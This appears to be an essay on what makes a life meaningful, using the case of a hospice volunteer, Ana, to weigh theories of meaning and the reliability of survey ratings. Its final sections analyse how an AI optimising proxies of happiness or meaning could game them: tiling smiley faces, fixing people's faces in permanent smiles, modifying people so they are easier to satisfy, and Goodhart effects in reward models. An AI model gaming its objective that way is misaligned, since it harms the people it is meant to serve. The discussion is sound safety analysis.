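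On this view, a person's life can't be meaningful if it doesn't engage them emotionally. Stevenson calls this the anti-alienation intuition in *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Stevenson rejects the view but thinks the intuition is the main reason people are attracted to it.

One objection to the view that meaningfulness lies wholly in experience is that someone could be fulfilled by staring at a goldfish all day. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly replies, in a commentary published in Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), that no normal adult would be. She argues that people who say a pet is all they need are usually wrong about the facts, for example because they believe that only their cat understands them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt agrees that we don't need a separate standard of worth, which he thinks could be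 elitist and might wrongly exclude activities that people build their lives around, such as breeding horses.

Arpaly is probably right about goldfish, but her reply relies on what people happen to be like. It doesn't cover Taylor's Sisyphus, because the gods changed what he wanted.

Taylor's theory seems to imply that Ana's year was meaningful. But unlike Sisyphus, who wants to roll stones and does, Ana wants to comfort her patients and doesn't comfort anyone. Her year had plenty of meaning if meaning consists in feeling fulfilled, but very little if it consists in succeeding at what one cares about. The second view is also subjective, since comforting patients counts only because Ana cares about it. So a theory can be subjective without placing meaning wholly in experience.

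### Meaning as what a life does for others

Stevenson argues that a life is meaningful insofar as it makes others better off, and meaningless insofar as it makes them worse off or does nothing for them. Its overall meaning is the good it does for others minus the harm. Ana's year did others neither good nor harm, so on this account its meaning is zero, however she felt about it.

The main argument for an objective theory is that people seem able to make mistakes about meaning. Stevenson describes an artist who spends years painting bowls of fruit, finds it meaningful, and later decides it was meaningless. If meaning were only a feeling, the artist would have been right both times. But someone who looks back and says "I thought it mattered, and it didn't" seems to be correcting an error, not just reporting a change of mood.

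Stevenson explains the anti-alienation intuition by treating fulfilment as a separate good, so that a life can be meaningful without being fulfilling. One of his own examples complicates this. Someone places orphaned children in caring homes but doesn't find the work meaningful, and Stevenson says this can be reason enough to quit. On his theory the work is very meaningful, so the person must be quitting for lack of fulfilment. If people act on fulfilment, it may also be what they want a utility function to capture.

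A designer using Stevenson's theory would have to decide what to compare Ana's year with. If she comforted her patients but another volunteer would have done it equally well, it is unclear whether she made them better off. Adding up benefits can also give the strange result that someone who slightly improves a tin opener, sparing a hundred million people a moment's irritation, has a more meaningful life than a nurse who comforts fifty dying people. Stevenson adapts related objections from debates about utilitarianism and argues that they fail.

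### Wolf's combination

Wolf thinks that meaning arises only when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on that attraction. This rules out someone devoted to a goldfish, which isn't worth a lifetime's attention, and someone who finds homes for orphans without caring about the work.

She starts from actions that neither self-interest nor duty explains well. She stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter, although she would rather sleep and doesn't think she is morally obliged to. She struggles with an article because she wants the argument to be sound. In such cases, people act because something outside themselves seems valuable, so it is hard to claim that they want only the feeling. Ana would presumably be dismayed to learn that her patients couldn't hear her, and having enjoyed believing they could wouldn't console her.

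Whether Wolf's theory counts Ana's year as meaningful depends on what we mean by a valuable project, a question raised by another commentator, John Koethe. We might mean that the project is of a valuable kind, or that it succeeded. Comforting the dying is a valuable kind of work, but Ana's work failed. Robert Adams, also commenting on Wolf, argues that a magnificent failure can make a life highly meaningful, citing the mastermind of the failed plot to kill Hitler. That seems right about the plotter, but his plot could have succeeded, whereas Ana could never have comforted her patients.

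The table shows the scores that three versions of Ana's year would get under these theories. The scores for fulfilment and benefit are made up, and Wolf doesn't propose a formula. Multiplying the scores is one simple way to require both fulfilment and benefit, while averaging them lets each contribute without the other.

| | Fulfilment | Benefit to others | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
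| She comforts her patients | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Nobody can hear her | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| She helps but feels nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

A function for felt fulfilment uses only the first column of numbers, so it gives the first two years the same score. Stevenson's function requires information about how everyone Ana affected would have fared without her, but not about her own feelings. Wolf's function requires Ana's feelings, a standard of worth and a record of what she did. If the standard applies to kinds of project instead of results, the year in which nobody hears her also gets 0.8 for worth, and its product rises from 0 to 0.72.

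### The experience machine

Ana's case is a mild version of a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and thought this showed that they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

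His argument was aimed at the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that it applies equally to any theory of well-being that counts only how life feels. A similar problem arises for meaning. The machine could give Ana every feeling of the hospice year without a real hospice, and a utility function that scored only feelings would give the real year and the simulated one the same number.

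*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that when Dan Weijers asked 79 people whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, only 16% said they would. However, about a third of those who refused seem to have ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were refusing mainly because they didn't want to give up the life they had, so he tested this by reversing the question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a visitor tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. Of the students who were told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to be unplugged. Only 13% did when told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% did when told they were really multimillionaire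 artists in Monaco.

De Brigard attributes these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Psychologists have also found this bias in more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% swapped when given the chance.

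The reversed question weakens Nozick's argument, because people who cared only about living in reality would have unplugged in all three versions. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation. Unplugging would have ended the students' familiar lives whether it led to prison or to Monaco, yet they answered those two versions very differently. About half also chose a reality they knew nothing about over the only life they remembered. Each version had only about 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is roughly one person.

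In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to create a less biased version of Nozick's thought experiment. People chose on behalf of Boris, a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% thought the machine would be best for him, an increase of about 40 percentage points over Nozick's version. In the slides for a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes 16 points of the increase to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality.

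Rowland objected that Boris's machine offered much more pleasure, so people could have chosen it while still thinking that reality mattered. When he gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, 73 chose reality. Of the other eight, seven gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a serious flaw that participants couldn't rate the two lives as equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better criticism is that choosing reality required no sacrifice from Boris. Even someone who thought there was only a small chance that reality mattered would choose it just in case, so the result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

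We also don't know exactly what people value about reality. In Weijers's newer experiments, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a place in a machine that was more enjoyable than real life. Among another 101 people, who were told that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. Much of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to particular people. De Brigard (2025) points out in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people already find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But the other users of Second Life are real, so someone who comforts a grieving stranger there has comforted a real person.

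These experiments tested what people would choose or judge to be best for someone, not whether they would judge a life in the machine to be meaningful. This difference affects a standard reply to Nozick. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that when two lives feel identical, people prefer the real one because it does more good for others, which is irrelevant to how good it is for the person living it. This is a reasonable objection to a test of well-being, but a much weaker one to a test of meaning, because the good a life does for others may be part of what makes it meaningful.

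### What ordinary people call meaningful

In six experiments, Michael Prinzing, Julian De Freitas and Barbara Fredrickson asked 2,539 people to judge how meaningful other people's lives were. How a person felt and what effect they had on the world each influenced these judgments independently. Positive feelings made a life seem more meaningful even when they came from something senseless, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. But participants didn't consider the life of someone engaged in morally bad activities meaningful, however fulfilled that person felt.

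The dictionary result counts against a strict version of Wolf's theory, in which fulfilment adds nothing without a worthwhile object. It fits the averaged column of the table better, and suggests that most people would give Ana's year some credit even though nobody could hear her. To explain the result about immoral lives, the average would need an extra rule, such as one under which serious wrongdoing cancels the credit for fulfilment. Stevenson's theory also implies that such lives are meaningless, but only because of the harm they do. A study could test whether people care about the harm or the wickedness by asking them about someone who tried to poison a village and accidentally cured it.

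Other researchers tested ideas from Wolf's work and found that people saw more meaning in the lives of those who were successful, competent and engaged in valuable goals. We would expect both success and valuable goals to matter if people have both of Koethe's senses of "valuable" in mind.

*The folk concept of the good life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found a similar sensitivity to morality in a related concept. Participants read about people who took part in socially accepted mistreatment of outsiders. For a large majority, judging someone's character to be bad made them much less likely to say that the person had a good life, but did not affect whether they called the person happy or thought the person was doing well. If people use "meaningful" more like "good life" than like "well-being", experiments on what is best for Boris may underestimate how much facts matter to meaning.

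These findings show how people use the word, and people could be wrong about what makes a life meaningful. Group averages can also hide disagreement. If half the participants had cared only about feelings and the other half only about effects, the averages would still have shown that both mattered, even though nobody considered both. For a designer who wants to know what Ana means, the averages are at best a starting point. The participants were also judging other people's lives, and might judge their own more or less leniently.

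### Checking the world instead of asking Ana

If meaningfulness has an objective part, other people can check some of it, which makes the function easier to evaluate. A doctor could read the sedation charts and find out that Ana's patients couldn't hear her. Ana could never learn this by examining her own feelings. The charts are evidence of whether her work achieved anything, not of how she felt, so they would be just as good if she kept her feelings to herself.

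The advantage is smaller than it looks, at least on Stevenson's theory. His function replaces Ana's well-being with other people's, which presumably depends partly on their feelings, and those are just as private as Ana's own.

An objective part also requires a standard of worth that a designer can defend. Stevenson's standard is clear, but it leaves out a good deal. Wolf's examples of what people love include practising the cello. On Stevenson's theory, a cellist who plays only for herself adds no meaning to her life by playing, because it does nothing for anyone else. Wolf's broader standard can include her, but then someone has to say which pursuits qualify. Engineering has fairly plain tests, such as whether a building survives an earthquake. Koethe points out that in art, especially new kinds of art, it is often unclear, even to the artist, whether a work is great or fraudulent.

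Wolf accepts that her view requires some objectivity about value, and thinks it is good for people to ask whether their pursuits deserve so much attention. But writing the answer into a utility function lets the designer decide for them. If the designer judges that horse breeding isn't worthwhile and multiplies fulfilment by zero, a devoted breeder's life scores zero, and the breeder cannot appeal. A less demanding rule would exclude only clearly worthless or harmful pursuits and score the rest by fulfilment. The designer would no longer have to rank the cello against gardening, but a pursuit just below the line would score zero while one just above it could get the maximum.

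The designer could instead let Ana supply the standard. She might say she would prefer a year that felt like 0.7 with patients who could hear her to one that felt like 0.9 with patients who couldn't. If so, she wants more than the feeling, just as she would rather a former patient were at peace than merely believe that the patient was. Her function should then include whether the patients were comforted, which a doctor could help to evaluate. Nobody would have to defend a standard of worth for everybody, but someone who sincerely cared only about a goldfish would get the highest score as long as the goldfish was doing well.

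## Do reports of meaning carry usable numbers?

To say that a year "felt like 0.7", someone needs a way to get the 0.7. In practice it would probably come from Ana's answer to a survey question, such as how worthwhile her work feels from 0 to 10. Economists, following Andrew Oswald, use the term "reporting function" for the unknown rule by which a person turns an inner state into an answer. If we knew Ana's reporting function, we could work backwards from her answer to her feeling. Since we don't, a utility function that uses her 7 has to assume some or all of the following:

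- Order: Ana's work feels more meaningful when she answers 7 than when she answers 6.
- Equal steps: the difference in feeling between a 6 and a 7 is the same as between a 2 and a 3.
- Stability: her 7 in December stands for the same feeling as her 7 in March.
- Comparability: her 7 stands for the same feeling as a colleague's 7.

Ratings that put years in the right order are enough for choosing between two certain years, but choosing between gambles requires cardinal utilities, so the steps on the rating scale must also be equal. Suppose Ana rates how meaningful her years in a hospice, a school and an office felt at 9, 6 and 2, and her utility is proportional to the feeling. If the steps are equal, the school is 4/7 (0.57) of the way from the office to the hospice, so it is better than a coin toss between those two, which is halfway (0.5). But if each step above 6 represents twice as much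 feeling as each step below it, the school is only 4/10 of the way up, and the coin toss is better.

### Changing the labels

Unequal steps also affect comparisons between groups. Suppose two hospices ask staff to rate their work as not very meaningful (1), fairly meaningful (2) or very meaningful (3). Everyone at hospice A answers 2, while at hospice B, 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 3. The means are 2.0 for A and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 for B, so work at A seems more meaningful.

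If we relabel "very meaningful" as 4, B's mean rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and B now leads. Nobody has changed their answer, and the three answers are still in the same order. If we know only the order, we have no reason to prefer either set of labels.

We could compare medians instead. The person in the middle answers 2 in group A and 1 in group B, so A leads whatever the labels are. But the median would be the same whether the 40% in group B found their work slightly or enormously more meaningful than group A did. A manager who wanted to maximise the total would need to know which.

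In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that almost any finding based on answers of this kind could be reversed by transforming the scale in a suitable way. They went further than relabelling the answers, which still treats everyone who gives the same answer as feeling the same. "Very meaningful" covers a range of feelings, and one group may be near the bottom of that range while another is near the top.

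One group can give clearly higher answers than another and still have a lower average feeling. In group C, 20% answer 1, 30% answer 2 and 50% answer 3. In group D, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. If the feelings of people who answer 3 average 2.6 in group C and 5 in group D, and everyone else's feelings match the number they chose, the average feeling is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.3 = 2.1 in group C and 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.5 in group D.

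### When a reversal is possible

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, worked out when relabelling can reverse a result. The test is to cut the scale between each pair of neighbouring answers and compare the shares of people above the cut. Everyone in group A is above the cut between 1 and 2, compared with 40% of group B, so A leads by 0.6. Nobody in group A is above the cut between 2 and 3, so there A trails by 0.4. The difference between the means is

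A − B = 0.6 × (step from 1 to 2) − 0.4 × (step from 2 to 3)

The difference between the two groups is 0.2 if the steps are equal and −0.2 if the upper step is twice the lower one. It is zero when the upper step is one and a half times the lower one, which means labelling the top answer 3.5.

If one group leads at every cut, all the terms are positive and no relabelling can reverse the result. For example, group C leads group D by 0.2 at both cuts, so only differences in feeling among people who gave the same answer could put D ahead.

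Kaiser and Vendrik applied the test to American surveys from 1973 to 2006 that asked people whether they were "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As national income per person rose, the shares of people giving the top and bottom answers both fell. With the usual labels of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly as income grew. It rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", but the rise isn't statistically significant under any set of labels. Bond and Lang did find a significant rise in the same data, mainly because their method let happiness vary with income among people who gave the same answer.

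Kaiser and Vendrik consider reversals of that second kind highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them. Some evidence now supports them. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British adults to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to say where their satisfaction fell within the answer they had chosen. The estimated effects of income, unemployment and other circumstances were nearly the same on the coarse and fine measures. In three other datasets, only two of 42 comparisons pointed to a problem. Extreme cases like groups C and D therefore seem unlikely in ordinary surveys, although the finer answer is still a report, and the test assumes that people space their answers evenly.

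### How evenly people space their answers

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that we should expect people to space the points on a survey scale evenly. They want to be understood, and when nobody has told them how to use the scale, equal steps are the obvious choice. Experiments on how people judge numbers within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, also suggest that they treat the steps as roughly equal.

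Satisfaction ratings also predict what people do later. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's satisfaction with their jobs, relationships, homes and health with whether they later changed jobs, divorced, moved or went to hospital. As Kaiser and Lepinteur describe the results, the chance of such an action changed by about the same amount with each step on the scale, in data from Britain, Germany and Australia. This is good evidence that the ratings track something real, since arbitrary numbers wouldn't predict these actions.

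The straight-line relation between reported feelings and leaving a job is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, because the argument assumes that the chance of leaving is proportional to the feeling. If people put up with a bad job until it became unbearable and then left quickly, the relation between feeling and leaving would be a curve. If they also reported their feelings in uneven steps, the relation between reports and leaving could still be a straight line.

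In a revised version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people directly about the spacing between answers. In April 2026, 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then saw a line with a randomly placed slider for each possible answer, and moved the sliders until the distances between them matched how they had understood the scale.

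Kaiser and Lepinteur summarise the results with a score, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers divided by its largest possible value. The score is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The example of groups A and B scores 0.2 when the top answer is labelled 3.5.

Among the 883 people who passed two checks on attention and understanding, the average score was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third scored below 0.2, and very few scored above 0.5. So most people come fairly close to even spacing.

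People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur tried other methods, including one that Oswald devised. People rated their own height from 0 (extremely short) to 10 (extremely tall), and later gave it in feet and inches. The average height of the people who chose each answer shows how far apart the answers are. This method gave a score of 0.14 for height, and scores of 0.17 and 0.24 for weight in two surveys. These results don't depend on people knowing how they use a scale, but they apply to satisfaction only if people rate it much as they rate height.

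In the 2025 version, the estimated spacing was slightly uneven under every method, but which gaps were wide depended on the method. Researchers therefore can't correct everyone's answers with one standard curve. They can only check whether a result holds under every curve about as uneven as people's scale use seems to be.

### Which results survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur put that question to 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals, all of which used life satisfaction, happiness or a similar rating as the outcome. If any labels in the right order are allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If the unevenness can't exceed 0.2, about 25% can. (The 2025 version drew the line at 0.15 and arrived at about a fifth, so the figure depends on where one stops calling a scale plausible.)

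Most of these estimates were for background variables that the papers never printed. Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions depended on, the statistically significant ones almost never changed sign within the plausible range, but about 85% of the barely significant ones could become insignificant.

Bond and Lang are right that order alone guarantees very little, but in practice researchers can usually trust the direction of a strong result. If a good survey finds that time with patients makes nurses' work feel more worthwhile, relabelling the answers probably won't reverse that finding.

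A utility function must specify how much of one thing makes up for another, as well as whether each is good or bad. Kaiser and Lepinteur used answers from 1.2 million Americans to estimate how much extra income would offset the lower ratings that unemployed people give their lives. No relabelling of the ratings could make unemployment appear beneficial, but the amount of income depended on how evenly the ratings are spaced. If the steps are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. If their unevenness can be as high as 0.2, the figure could be anything from $186,000 to $312,000.

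The same presumably applies to the "money-meaning frontier" that Ashraf and colleagues estimated from office workers' pay and survey answers. More meaningful work may well make up for lower pay, but the exchange rate between them depends partly on how much difference in meaning the workers saw between one answer and the next.

### Whether two people's answers can be compared

Even if each person's ratings rose in equal steps, Ana's 7 and her colleague's 7 would still be on separate scales. The economist Lionel Robbins doubted in the 1930s that science could ever connect such scales. He retold a story about a Brahmin who heard an official explain Bentham's principle of counting everyone's happiness equally. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no observation that would disprove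 the claim. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding.

People may use different numbers for the same feeling, and the same circumstances may produce stronger feelings in one person than in another. Researchers have made some progress with the first problem.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. They showed people grey circles and asked how dark each one was, from 0 to 100. They also asked about the curviness of lines, the size of a region on a map of an invented continent, and short descriptions of situations, such as having a good or bad memory. If Ana and her colleague see the same circle in the same way, but she rates it 20 points higher, they must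 be using the scale differently.

The researchers analysed the answers of 3,358 American workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom answered 18 calibration questions. They found that two numbers described a person's habits fairly well. A "shifter" records whether someone tends to give higher or lower answers than other people, and a "stretcher" records how much of the scale they use. Leaving out random error, the model is roughly

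answer = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common answer − 60)

where the common answer is what people would give on average if they were all in the same state. The shifter averages 0 and the stretcher averages 1.

Suppose Ana and a colleague both find their work meaningful at a level people would rate 80 on average. Ana has a stretcher of 1.4 and a shifter of 0, so she answers 60 + 1.4 × 20 = 88. Her colleague has a stretcher of 0.6 and a shifter of −8, so he answers 60 − 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 64. Neither is unusual, since Benjamin and colleagues estimated that 95% of people's stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6 and that shifters have a standard deviation of about 8 points. A manager who took the answers at face value would think the colleague needed help.

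### What calibration can correct

To check their correction, Benjamin and colleagues also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to report it in feet and inches. After both measures were standardised, the slope between them was 0.49 before the correction and 0.85 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. This is strong evidence that the correction removes real differences in how people use numbers.

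Adjusting for differences in how people use the response scale left the familiar relations between life satisfaction and things like income, marriage and religion much the same, but changed several results about anxiety. People's use of the scale differed less around 70, near the average answer for life satisfaction, than around 55, near the average for a lack of anxiety.

The correction had a much larger effect on inequality. Benjamin and colleagues based four of their questions on the ONS questions about personal well-being. For all four, the variance between people fell by more than half. About four-fifths of the reduction came from removing random errors in the answers, and the rest came from correcting for differences in scale use. Surveys may therefore make people's lives seem more unequal than they are.

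Caspar Kaiser reviewed the work in The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. He called it a major methodological innovation but thought it needed more diverse and reliable samples.

The method also relies on people rating their lives much as they rate circles. People who gave higher answers about circles, lines and maps also tended to give higher answers about their well-being, which is some evidence for this, but the correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.39 for the described situations, perhaps because those are more like questions about one's own life. Readers may also have filled in missing details from their own lives, so that happier people were rating happier situations. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. The rest is specific to the subject, so it can't be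 measured by asking people to rate grey circles.

The correction works for groups but not for individuals, which is the main difficulty for Ana's employer. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in measuring one person's stretcher is 0.27, almost as large as the differences between people. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other group statistics, and think correcting each person's answer is unlikely to be fruitful. The employer could use their method to compare two large hospices, but not to decide whether Ana or her colleague finds the work more meaningful.

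Even so, the Brahmin could be right. If all his feelings were ten times as strong as other people's, he could still rate the circles as they do and call an ordinary good day a 7. Calibration shows how people assign numbers to things they can all see. Someone who wants to add up Ana's and her colleague's feelings must still assume that a full scale is worth the same for both, which is Robbins's ethical assumption.

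### The same person at different times

Ana's answers in March and December at least come from the same person. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people a second time, typically after seven weeks, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers (how much of the scale people use) had persisted, so someone who uses only the middle of the scale will probably keep doing so. Shifters (people's general tendency to give high or low answers) were less stable, with about half of the variation persisting.

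A year of hospice work could change Ana's use of the scale more than seven ordinary weeks would. She might answer 7 when she starts, because the work seems about as meaningful as any she can imagine. By December she may have sat with a dying man and his estranged son, and decided to keep the top of the scale for days like that. If she still answers 7, her work may feel as meaningful as before, or it may feel much more meaningful and she has raised her standard for a 7. Benjamin and colleagues point out that such changes can look like adaptation, in which people get used to good or bad circumstances and their feelings return to normal. Grey circles would show whether Ana had become a harsher judge of everything, but not of meaning in particular.

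Some people round their answers to a few values, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that this rounding has a large effect on life satisfaction data, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does it. Allowing for it helps to explain why more educated people had seemed no more satisfied than others with the same income. Similarly, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people with more education spaced their answers slightly more evenly, and they note that qualitative research by Mark Fabian and colleagues is consistent with this. If Ana only ever answers 5 or 10, her work could become much more meaningful without her answer changing, and then a small further improvement could raise it from 5 to 10.

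### From satisfaction to meaning

Nearly all this evidence is about satisfaction and happiness. Kaiser and Lepinteur's slider task was about life satisfaction, as were 77% of the estimates they reproduced. The rest used happiness or a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Benjamin and colleagues' set of four questions comes closest to testing meaning directly, because it draws on a question about whether what people do is worthwhile.

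The relabelling problem applies fully to reports of meaning, because the mathematics holds for any ordered set of answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur examined estimates based on ratings of trust, risk, political preferences and other attitudes in five leading journals, and found that between 44% and 58% could change sign under some relabelling, compared with 41% for well-being. Estimates based on questions about meaning are probably vulnerable too.

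Adding up several answers on a questionnaire also relies on equal steps between scores. Ana's five scores for the presence of meaning were 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6, which total 30. A colleague with four 7s and a 2 also gets 30. If the step from 2 to 3 is twice as large as the others, every score of 3 or more should go up by one. Ana's total then becomes 35 and her colleague's 34.

The evidence that people space their answers fairly evenly probably applies to reports of meaning too, at least if Plant is right about why they do it. His explanation isn't specific to satisfaction, and the scores for height and life satisfaction were similar. Repeating the slider task with the question about whether people's activities are worthwhile would test this.

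People's ratings of meaning are likely to be harder to compare than their ratings of satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues assume that everyone would rank the possible states in the same order, even if they rated them differently. They admit that this assumption may fail for a broad question like life satisfaction, because people weigh the parts of their lives differently, and that it is more plausible for a narrow one, such as how well one can remember things. Meaning is also broad, and Steger and colleagues deliberately let people apply their own idea of it. If Ana thinks a year of nursing is more meaningful than a year of practising the cello, and her colleague thinks the reverse, no shifter and stretcher can convert her answers into his.

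Calibration questions about meaning would also be hard to write. A researcher could describe a week in a hospice and ask people how meaningful it was. But if Ana answered 90 and her colleague answered 50, they might be using the scale differently or disagreeing about the week.

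## Do the signs of meaning stay reliable when something optimises them?

A machine with Ana's survey answers as its objective would constantly try to raise them, and it might find ways that have nothing to do with how her work feels. People have argued about this problem for more than twenty years, at first about smiles rather than survey answers.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that signs of happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done. Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness,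 because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could satisfy this measure without making anyone happy. In an exchange quoted in Hibbard's (2003) reply, he suggested that the machine could drug people or manufacture quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. By 2006 his example had changed from mannequins to molecular pictures of smiley faces, which the machine would spread across the galaxy.

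In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Hibbard (2006) also pointed out on a mailing list that the machine in his revised 2004 design would keep learning what happiness looked like, with people's agreement as its reward.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as we would like, and set out the argument at length in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Any machine can tell a picture of a smiley face from one of a smiling person. But suppose it is trained with smiling people as positive examples and frowning people, cats and boats as negative ones. "Smiling people" and "anything with a smile on it" both fit these examples, so the examples don't determine which category the machine will learn. Yudkowsky illustrates this with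 a story, which he says may not be true, about an army neural network trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise clouds instead.

Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on one another to classify things the same way, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus if rewarded for agreeing with it.

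Hibbard seems to have been right about recognition. Current AI models can easily tell a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the machine counts only smiles on real human faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it could fix their faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard's later design has a similar problem, because a machine designed to seek agreement could make things that resemble people agreeing.

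Hibbard accepted something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that his machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily, and that this admission made the smiley-face argument moot. A machine optimising for meaning could do the same. Solving the pointers problem would identify exactly which feeling Ana has in mind, but lowering her standards might still be easier than improving her work.

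### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, Heylighen says that judging scientists by how many papers they publish encourages them to split their results into many small papers.

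*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. All four could affect Ana:

- Regressional: the sign contains some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing large errors.
- Extremal: the sign tracks meaning in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. More time with patients may make Ana's week more meaningful up to 40 hours, but not at 90.
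- Causal: something changes the sign without changing the meaning, as when her employer edits her survey answer.
- Adversarial: someone exploits the sign for their own purposes. If enthusiastic diaries earn better shifts, Ana's colleagues will write enthusiastic diaries.

### Choosing by a noisy sign

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a machine scores a large number of jobs by how meaningful Ana would find them. Each score *S* is the job's true meaning *V* plus an error *X*. Both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of 0, and the error has nothing to do with the true meaning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes

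expected *V* = *S* × Var(*V*) ÷ (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If the two variances are equal, a job that scores 4 has an expected meaning of only 2. It could have a true meaning of 4 and no error, or no meaning and an error of 4, but the likeliest combination is 2 of each. If the error has only a quarter of the variance, the expected meaning is 4 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2.

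This error is disappointing but not dangerous, because the job with the highest score still has the highest expected meaning and the machine should choose it. Someone who knows the variances can also correct for the error in advance, in this case by halving every score.

The result is very different if the error has heavy tails, so that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks roughly like a bell curve in the middle, but in its standard form about one error in 160 is above 100 or below −100. The table gives the expected meaning of a job when its true meaning follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

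| Score | Normal error | Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With Cauchy errors, a job that scores 100 is a worse choice than one that scores 2. A score of 100 almost always comes from an error of about 100, so it gives almost no information about the job.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose the machine considers only options that score above some threshold. If the score's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of those options approaches the average for all options, which is what the machine would get by choosing at random. If the errors instead have light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

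Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers by predicting what people would prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Both models were fairly small, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

A survey answer between 0 and 10 can be wrong by at most 10 points, which is an advantage. But if a machine counts smiles, or adds up answers from everyone it can reach, the error in its total has no such limit.

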